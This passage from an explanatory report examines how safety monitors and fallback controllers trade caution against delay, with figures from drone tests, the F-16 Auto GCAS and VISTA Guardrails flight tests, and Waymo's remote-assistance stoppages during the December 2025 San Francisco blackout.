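| 0.5% | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 0.005% | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| 0.0001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate tenfold removes 4,500 unneeded takeovers, but five in six of the remaining takeovers are unneeded. To match Li Auto's ratio of 100 to 1, this monitor could raise only about one false alarm per million safe decisions. Catching every hazard instead of 99% would barely change the share of takeovers that are needed.

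Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. With two intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

Engineers often reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more hazards. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when drivers will take control back from driving assistance. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught only 28% of these events. If the tenfold improvement in the example lowered the catch rate from 99% to 90%, the share of takeovers that were needed would still rise from 2% to 15%, but the monitor would miss 10 of every 100 hazards instead of 1.

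The example also depends on what counts as a decision. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes about a million checks in 28 hours, so 5,000 separate false alarms would average about three a minute. If each false alarm lasts 10 seconds, it spans 100 checks, and 5,000 false-alarm checks amount to 50 takeovers. Converting a false-alarm rate per check into takeovers per hour therefore requires knowing how long alarms last.

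A low share of needed takeovers can be acceptable if each prevents serious harm and the unneeded ones are cheap. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting a robot arm is still worthwhile:

break-even rate = p/(1 − p) × d × S/C

In one test, 13.7% of runs failed, and a monitor that watched for lack of progress detected 88% of the failures, usually more than halfway through the run. A failed run needed a restart anyway, so stopping it early saved only some running time, equivalent to about 0.09 restarts. Stopping a good run lost the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts. To break even, the monitor could stop no more than 1% of good runs, but it stopped 7%.

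In the two main tests, even a detector that spotted every failure at once would not be worth using if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of good runs. These break-even rates are low partly because every failure was a timeout that damaged nothing. If each failure also did damage worth one restart, and the alarm came in time to prevent it, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using.

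### Conservatism in learned safety filters

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) introduced a way to measure how cautious a safety filter must be because of a robot's learned picture of its surroundings. Some robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of their actions. Its encoder compresses camera images and other sensor data into a list of numbers, called the latent, which a latent safety filter uses to accept or refuse each proposed action. If the encoder leaves out an obstacle, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce the same latent, and the filter must then refuse the action in both or accept it in both.

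#### The definition of overlap

The method starts with recorded actions that the researchers have labelled safe or hazardous. It groups them into cells of similar latents and actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 30%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including any safe actions in that cell. If it refuses only those cells, it refuses exactly this share.

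The result depends on the size of the cells, so it is mainly useful for comparing encoders at the same setting. The best encoder's overlap was about 45%, but it rose to 53% with half as many groups of latents and fell to 37% with twice as many.

#### The test and its results

The researchers simulated a ball that had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. They placed a block, visible only in the camera images, somewhere in the maze. The fallback was to brake. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards, which the researchers could check by running both in the simulation. In 3,000 recorded episodes, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

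They compared three designs. The first added a filter to an unchanged world model. The second also used the safety labels to train the world model. The third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels. For each design, they used hazards held out of training to set the filter's threshold so that it would accept a new hazard with at most 2% probability.

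| | Unchanged world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap might suggest, because they could make different decisions within a cell and accept a few hazards. With no filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters reduced contacts to 4% and 1%, but they stopped the ball short of the goal in most episodes where the goal was reachable.

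#### Where the excess caution came from

Mootz and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoders. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had not kept it. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

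The team also trained the same kind of classifier on the exact positions of the ball and the block, and it still refused 26% of safe actions. Part of the caution must therefore come from how well the classifier learned, rather than from lost information. When the team tightened the limit on accepted hazards from 2% to 0.2%, the separate encoder's filter refused 28% of safe actions instead of 16%. At a limit of 20%, all three designs refused about 4%.

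The results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner chooses different ones. Still, the test shows that a low overall miss rate can hide a much higher one for a particular kind of hazard. The filter on the unchanged world model missed 1.8% of all hazards, within its limit, but 15% of those that the block caused.

### Checklist for a published takeover rate

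- **What counts as a takeover?** The total may include small corrections, routine handovers or every check during one long alarm.
- **What were the conditions?** A rate from open, quiet routes does not carry over to crowded ones.
- **How long did takeovers last, and what did the worst one cost?** The answer should include costs to people outside the operation.
- **Who decided which takeovers were unneeded?** Look for the definition as well as the method, whether replay, shadow running or expert review.
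- **How many hazards did the monitor miss?** Ask for each type of hazard separately.
- **What is the comparison?** It could be the main controller alone, the fallback alone or an older safeguard.
- **Did the machine finish its work?** Average task times may leave out the runs that stopped.
- **Did anyone change the threshold during the period?** A falling rate may mean a better main controller or a looser safeguard.

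## Results from drones and aircraft

Desai and colleagues' 2018 drone results are detailed enough to estimate how long takeovers lasted and how much time they added. They also show how often the fallback took over too late.

### The SOTER drone

The main controller came with PX4, an open-source autopilot. The team also tried a machine-learning controller on a figure-of-eight path, and it too sometimes went dangerously off course.

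The short course took 10 seconds with the main controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone, and 14 with switching. If each controller flew at its usual pace during the flight with switching, the fallback covered about 29% of the course and was probably in control for about 7 of the 14 seconds.

In the 104-hour simulation, the drone had three fallbacks. One steered it away from obstacles, another landed it when the battery ran low, and the third took over when the route planner produced a route through an obstacle. The team had put bugs in the planner to make this happen sometimes. The three fallbacks took over 109 times in total and were in charge for less than 4% of the time, so a takeover lasted at most 2.3 minutes on average.

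Desai and colleagues did not time the same journeys without the fallbacks, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the fallbacks slowed the drone. The slowdown was at most about 2% if the fallbacks flew at the same relative pace as on the short course, and at most about 4% if the drone made no progress during takeovers. Both estimates leave out the time lost to crashes.

Late switching caused 34 crashes, about one every three hours. These are probably separate from the 109 takeovers, which the team counted as failures avoided. If so, the fallback came too late in 34 of 143 attempts, or 24%.

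The proof assumes that both controllers run on time, so these crashes do not contradict it. In the team's sample code, the monitor runs every 150 milliseconds and the fallback every 60. At those rates, the fallback should run at least twice after the monitor's order before the drone could leave the safe set, so the computer must have missed those runs. The team had used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee when a program will run. Buyers of a verified fallback should therefore ask for evidence that the machine's own computer keeps to the schedule, such as a log of missed deadlines under heavy load.

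The team did not fly the same 104 hours with the main controller alone, so nobody knows how many crashes the fallbacks prevented. They also ran the software on a real drone and published videos of those flights, but no takeover rates.

### Newer drone tests

Later researchers have made the monitor's calculation much faster. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) describes a safety filter that runs 100 times a second on a small computer carried by the drone. At each step, the filter predicts where the fallback could take the drone in less than 5 milliseconds of computation, then finds the safe command closest to the main controller's in less than 1 millisecond. The prediction allows for disturbances, including errors in the model of the drone, whereas Desai and colleagues assumed no wind.

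Llanes and colleagues tested the filter on two real drones by ordering both to fly to the same point. The filter kept them a safe distance apart. The researchers restricted each drone to a vertical plane to keep the calculation small. The test involved a single planned conflict, so it cannot show how often the filter would act in ordinary flying.

In outdoor flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a filter stopped a drone flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence, a virtual limit on where an aircraft may fly. The University of Houston's *New Autonomous Monitor Prevents Drone Crashes in Real Time* describes laboratory tests of a filter that monitors a drone's tilt and position and pushes it back from a geofence. These results come from real drones, so they are better evidence that a safeguard can run fast enough in flight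 than SOTER's simulation is. But they don't include takeover rates or journey times, so the SOTER figures remain more useful for estimating how much a safeguard slows a flight.

### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

Singletary and colleagues also tested their filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force uses to try out new flight software. In September 2024, pilots flew the jet five times at Edwards Air Force Base in California and tried to break the filter's limits. The main controller in these tests was a human pilot, although the filter can also supervise an AI controller.

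#### How the filter blends commands

Guardrails uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety margin that is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable set. Many filters of this type solve an optimization problem at every step to find the nearest safe command. Guardrails takes a weighted average of two commands instead, which needs less computing:

1. It simulates the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state.
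2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. The result is a single number, h.
3. It calculates a weight, λ = e^(−βh), where β is a setting that engineers choose. If h is zero or less, λ is 1.
4. It sends the aircraft (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the fallback's command.

Suppose engineers choose β so that the fallback has a weight of 10% when the predicted margin is 1,000 feet. Its weight is then 32% at 500 feet, 63% at 200 feet and 100% at zero. At 2,000 feet it is 1%, which a pilot would hardly notice. A larger β leaves the pilot in control for longer but makes the shift to the fallback more abrupt.

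#### What happened in the tests

The filter completed all 14 planned test points, which combined three kinds of limit. Load factor is the force on the aircraft and pilot, measured in multiples of normal gravity (g).

| Limit | What the pilot did | How the filter responded |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | Capped the command, though the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
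| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor | Kept the aircraft between them and left the pilot partly in control throughout |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary, with almost full control |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, with the nose about five degrees down | Banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, until the pilot took over and ended the test |
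| All three | Made repeated attempts, for 10 minutes in one test | Kept the aircraft inside the geofence and above the floor, again with slight load overshoots |

The overshoots occurred because the filter limited the load it commanded, and its model of the aircraft's response was too simple to predict the small excess. A larger margin or a more detailed model could remove the excess. Singletary and colleagues' model also ignores wind and changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

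The filter had two drawbacks for the pilot. It began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, so the pilot lost some control while there was still room to descend. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the fallback's weight rose near the limit and fell as the aircraft moved away. Giving the fallback more weight near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more control.

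The researchers used pilots' comments on how the manoeuvres felt to tune the fallback, but did not publish any pilot ratings. The tests are strong evidence that the filter can withstand a pilot who is trying to defeat it. Because the pilots were deliberately provoking the filter, the tests cannot show how often it would intervene on a normal flight.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014, so the system has a long record in daily service. It prevents a working aircraft from hitting the ground when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine.

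Older safeguards only warned the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the F-16 had received six such systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The systems also tended to warn too early, which annoyed pilots and led them to ignore the warnings or switch the systems off.

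#### Acting at the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer locates the aircraft on the map, finds the highest points of the ground ahead, and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. If that path is about to touch the ground, the system pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the takeover approaches.

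The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system set the timing of its takeovers by measuring when pilots would object. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flights in which test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

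Burns said that pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. Her team therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for the pilot to recover without help but early enough for the computer to do so. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers 64 to 206 metres in that time.

Lyons and colleagues call the time available for a takeover the nuisance budget. It starts when a pilot would no longer consider a takeover a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Any allowance for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted pull-up has to fit within this budget. SOTER's designers instead added up the worst cases and accepted however many takeovers resulted.

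The Auto GCAS team put doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft first, avoiding interference with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. The team would therefore rather fail to prevent some collisions than interrupt safe flying. The system is meant to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past, whereas a verified fallback offers complete protection as long as its assumptions hold.

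The fallback can act so late partly because it pulls up hard. A conscious pilot can make the pull-up harder by pulling on the stick. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system saved did this, reached 7 g, and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

The F-22 fighter uses the same recovery manoeuvres but starts them at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. That altitude is the same for every dive, so if engineers set it high enough to recover from a fast, steep dive, the system will also interrupt shallow dives that the pilot could have ended safely.

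#### Test flights and lives saved

By late 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet. The true failure rate in the tested conditions is therefore probably below 0.2%. Testers have since adjusted the predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to extend the protection and reduce nuisance takeovers, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

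Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life, according to an Air Force text that DefenceTalk republished. The actual count of people has already passed that forecast:

- By July 2020, the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.
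- A later total, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, was 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.
- In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the total at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system, so this last figure comes from a company that sells it.

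In several of these cases, it is unusually clear what would have happened without a takeover. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, and pilots often remain incapacitated for much longer.

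The counts leave out unneeded takeovers in service, which could easily outnumber the saves. The system has saved about one aircraft a year, and by 2016 the Air Force had fitted it to more than 600. If each of 600 aircraft had one unneeded takeover every ten years, there would be 60 a year, and only about 2% of takeovers would be needed. Pilots might still accept the unneeded takeovers, since each pilot would rarely experience one and it would last only a few seconds.

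#### Avoiding other aircraft

Preventing collisions in the air is harder because both aircraft move. The systems on airliners warn the pilot and recommend a manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed a system for fighters that takes control and can perform nine manoeuvres. The two aircraft continually exchange data to coordinate their manoeuvres, and the system acts only at the last moment so that pilots can still practise close combat.

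The laboratory then combined this with ground avoidance, because pulling up from the ground could steer a jet into another aircraft. The combined system did well in flight tests in 2017. Air Force Research Laboratory staff later said they could not put it into service without a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft. The US Defense Department projected that it would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone. That forecast depends on the system entering service, unlike the ground-avoidance totals, which are counts of past rescues.

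#### Whether pilots leave it on

F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its value depends on whether they trust it enough to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about the absence of false alarms. They also valued the system's reliability, its warning arrows, and that it pulls up the way pilots are trained to. All 15 were experimental test pilots who had seen the system work many times, so their views may not match those of pilots in ordinary squadrons.

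*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* draws on a survey of a larger group, 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service. It examined how their use of the system related to how useful and easy to use they found it. All the F-16 pilots Fighter Sweep interviewed liked the system. These surveys and interviews suggest that pilots accept it, but measuring how often they switch it off would require records from the aircraft.

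Some air forces are also asking for the automatic ground collision avoidance system. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US released new flight software for testing that July. Israel is buying the system for its own F-16s for tens of millions of dollars, NEWSru.co.il reports.

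Pilots could also come to trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to prevent every crash might fly more aggressively, and could use the warning arrows to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly. The designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before, so a change in behaviour could offset some of the safety the system adds.

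## Results from driverless cars

Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless cars in commercial service need human help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote assistance staff intervene. All seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo called the frequency a trade secret. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count differently. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

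A raw count of requests would be hard to interpret. According to Waymo's reply, its cars send a request whenever more context might help, even if they could confidently continue, and they usually resolve the question before anyone answers. Such requests cause almost no delay. A request amounts to a takeover only if the car stands still or changes its plan until somebody replies. The useful figures would be the share of requests that delay a car and the length of the delay. Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that requests per mile have fallen, but gave no numbers for either.

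Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were for unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and steering around obstacles. These shares don't show whether the total number of sessions fell.

The companies were more open about what happens when no help comes. An Aurora truck should pull off the freeway. A Motional car stays in a minimal risk condition while staff drive out to it. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of cars in service if the assistants can't keep up. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. But in San Francisco in December 2025, slow answers held up Waymo's cars even though the connection was working.

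### What California's counts measure

California requires companies to report several events that resemble takeovers. The best known is the disengagement, when a test driver ends automated driving. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025. They exclude service under deployment permits, which includes paid driverless rides, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV also does not intend the reports for comparing companies.

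Disengagements are a poor substitute for a takeover rate because they include routine and precautionary interventions by a person at the wheel and omit every stop on a paid ride. California's DMV decided in 2026 to replace them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The table compares disengagements with the newer measures.

| Measure | What counts | Why it isn't a takeover rate |
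|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | A test driver ends automated driving for any reason | It leaves out paid driverless service |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a fault prevents the system from driving reliably | It leaves out precautionary takeovers |
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck (the rules refer to manual intervention) | It may leave out cars that later drive on |
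| Braking event | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | It leaves out gentle stops and slower streets |
| Stoppage event | A car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help | It leaves out shorter stops |

Companies had asked for the narrower system-failure measure, and the California DMV agreed because it wanted data on faults, not on "conservative safety practices". This measure makes sense for finding defects, but it removes the record of precautionary takeovers, which researchers would need to measure how conservative a fallback is.

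California's new rules, now in effect, require companies to report system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, and let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating weather, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The exact duties depend on the type of permit, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to deploy fully driverless cars to report its immobilizations and braking events from the previous 12 months.

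The measure of stoppage events comes from a different regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. CPUC introduced it after driverless cars had blocked traffic, light rail and emergency crews, according to its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Of the state's measures, this one comes closest to counting disruptive takeovers. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help. The measure may not distinguish a car that is stuck from one that is waiting for an answer it could do without.

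The CPUC (2024) adopted the measure expecting it to "inform public understanding" of service interruptions. But the public sees little of this data because Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, although it made an exception for the blackout.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It described the day as follows:

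- **Noon.** The first signals failed. For several hours, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and assistants took longer to answer.
- **About 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park cars or bring them back.
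- **The next day.** Service resumed, except where the power was still out.

The fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in those 11 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually, including some cars that were already parked out of the way. The city's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, from the SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 public hearing, is consistent with this, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

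The same summary's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of events, not vehicles. At most 829 cars were involved, averaging nearly two events each.

Each event lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly much longer. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles the company had per remote operator.

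Some of these stops did not involve a fallback. Waymo says the count can include cars caught in congestion, waiting behind a stationary vehicle or reacting to erratic drivers. The robotaxis themselves caused some of that congestion. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that photographs from the evening show them blocking one another (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*).

#### Blocked emergency crews

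The city's most serious complaint is that a few cars, at least three, obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance and blocking two fire responses, as described above. One of the fires, at a substation, had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to emergency staff, taking almost an hour in one case.

In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved themselves and declines to speculate about the wider effect on their work, so the evidence for the delays comes only from the city. Waymo did apologize at the hearing for the disruption, and it acknowledged that the surge in requests had slowed answers on its hotline for first responders.

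#### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and it waits at the junction until someone replies. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions they were designed to cross unaided.

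Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, stoppages would have affected fewer than one in four crossings. The real share must be lower because many stops had other causes.

Some of the 96% of stops that ended with the car driving on may have been needed, because the car could go on safely only after an assistant had checked the junction. Waymo could estimate the share of unneeded stops by replaying each one in simulation, as its engineers did for test cars in Phoenix, or by counting how often assistants told a car not to go, but it has published neither result.

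Smith questions whether such a stop is a proper fallback. A car with level 4 automation, the class Waymo claims, is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. At the time, the industry's definition set no minimum standard for where or how a car may stop.

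### How a backlog forms

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles. A simple calculation shows how such a system can work well on most days and fail suddenly. Its inputs are assumptions, except for the staffing, the fleet size and the number of dark traffic signals.

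This estimate assumes that a request takes an assistant one minute and that ordinary work keeps 25 of the 70 assistants busy, leaving 45 for the blackout. It also assumes that 800 cars are driving in the affected area and that they cross the 7,000 dark signals at an even rate over the six hours before the service stops. Together, the cars then reach about 20 dark signals a minute, or one per car every 40 minutes. The estimate pessimistically assumes that a car sends a request at every dark signal.

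If the assistants can keep up, a car waits one minute. If they can't, the wait grows until

wait = N/C − T

where N is the number of cars, C is the number of requests that assistants can answer per minute, and T is how long a car drives between requests. With 15 assistants available, for example, each car gets an answer every 800/15, or 53, minutes. It spends 40 of those minutes driving and the other 13 waiting.

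| Assistants available for dark signals | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 minute | 20 |
| 30 | 1 minute | 20 |
| 15 | 13 minutes | 200 |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 400 |

Cutting the number of assistants from 45 to 30 does not affect the cars, but cutting it to 15 leaves a quarter of them stopped once the queue has built up. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, about 150 cars would already be waiting some ten minutes each, and each wait would count as a stoppage event.

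In the example, no queue forms when all 45 assistants are available, even though cars request help at every dark signal. An overall staff shortage is therefore not an obvious explanation for what happened. The requests may have come in bursts, as Waymo's description of a spike suggests, or taken much longer than a minute each. Fewer assistants may have been on duty in December, or only some of them may have been able to help, because Waymo's system sends each request to an agent trained for that type of question.

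Smith suspects that some operators sort and assign queued requests poorly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. For example, if one robotaxi is blocking three others, answering the three first doesn't get any of them moving.

The calculation also shows that if each car sent half as many requests, 15 assistants could handle them all and the wait would fall from 13 minutes to one minute.

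### How Waymo reduced the requests

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send. By the end of January 2026, it had a system for marking areas that have lost power, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. It had also set up an alert for sudden rises in these requests so that staff can step in sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

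The change to the cars loosens a safeguard. Waymo said it would let them navigate dark junctions "more decisively", so they now cross some junctions where they would once have waited for confirmation. There are reasonable grounds for this, since the checks date from an earlier stage of deployment, the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals, and the change gives them new information as well as moving a threshold. It also applies only where there is an outage, so a single dark signal elsewhere can still prompt a request for confirmation.

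Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car to stay put, or the number of requests before and after the change, so it is unclear how much protection the checks had given. If assistants almost never told a car to stay put, the takeovers Waymo removed were mostly unneeded, but if they did so once in every 50 requests, the cars may now be making mistakes that a person used to catch.

The alert carries no such risk, because it does not change how the cars drive. Zoox's policy of taking cars out of service when assistants are overloaded has the same advantage, although it reduces the number of rides. A company could use either one to limit a backlog whose cause it had not foreseen. Marking blackouts helps only with blackouts, so a burst of questions about flooded streets or earthquake debris would still reach the same assistants.

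The blackout also came up when Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of California. San Diego's transit agency protested that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited San Francisco as an example. CPUC staff asked Waymo in May 2026 for more detail on how it protects riders during major disruptions, then approved the expansion in August (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). They reviewed only the passenger safety plan, because safety on the road is the DMV's responsibility. The approval therefore doesn't show that anyone outside Waymo has tested the new behaviour at dark signals.

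### Harm from too little caution

A company that measured only the delays its safeguards cause would keep loosening them, but a safeguard that fails to act can do far more harm than one that acts unnecessarily. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Two recent Waymo cases caused no injuries, but they show different ways a fallback can fail to protect people.

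#### The Austin school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

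Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better. But the Waymo car had already stopped safely, and it would have obeyed the law with only a short delay if it had waited until the stop arms folded. It passed the bus illegally because of the answer a human gave it.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. A car can check some advice against its sensors. For example, if an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the sensors will show the cyclist. In Austin, the car had requested help with the fact its system was uncertain about, so it had little to check the answer against.

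The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's median one-way delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds and the bus was standing still with its signals on.

If a wrong "yes" delays the car by 30 seconds and a wrong "no" could put a child at risk, a safer rule would require a second opinion before the car moves off but accept a single answer telling it to wait. This would need more staff time, which ran short in San Francisco, so a company would want to reserve it for a few dangerous situations.

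The problem was not limited to one agent's mistake. After Austin's school district reported at least 19 violations around its buses, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Violations continued after the recall, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. The NTSB is also investigating a case from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

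#### California's freeway restriction

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency cited two recent incidents in the Bay Area, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, where crews and equipment were at risk. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

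Waymo noted that the incursions caused no injuries or collisions, but they were not the first. The company had paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones, and the DMV found that the problem had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

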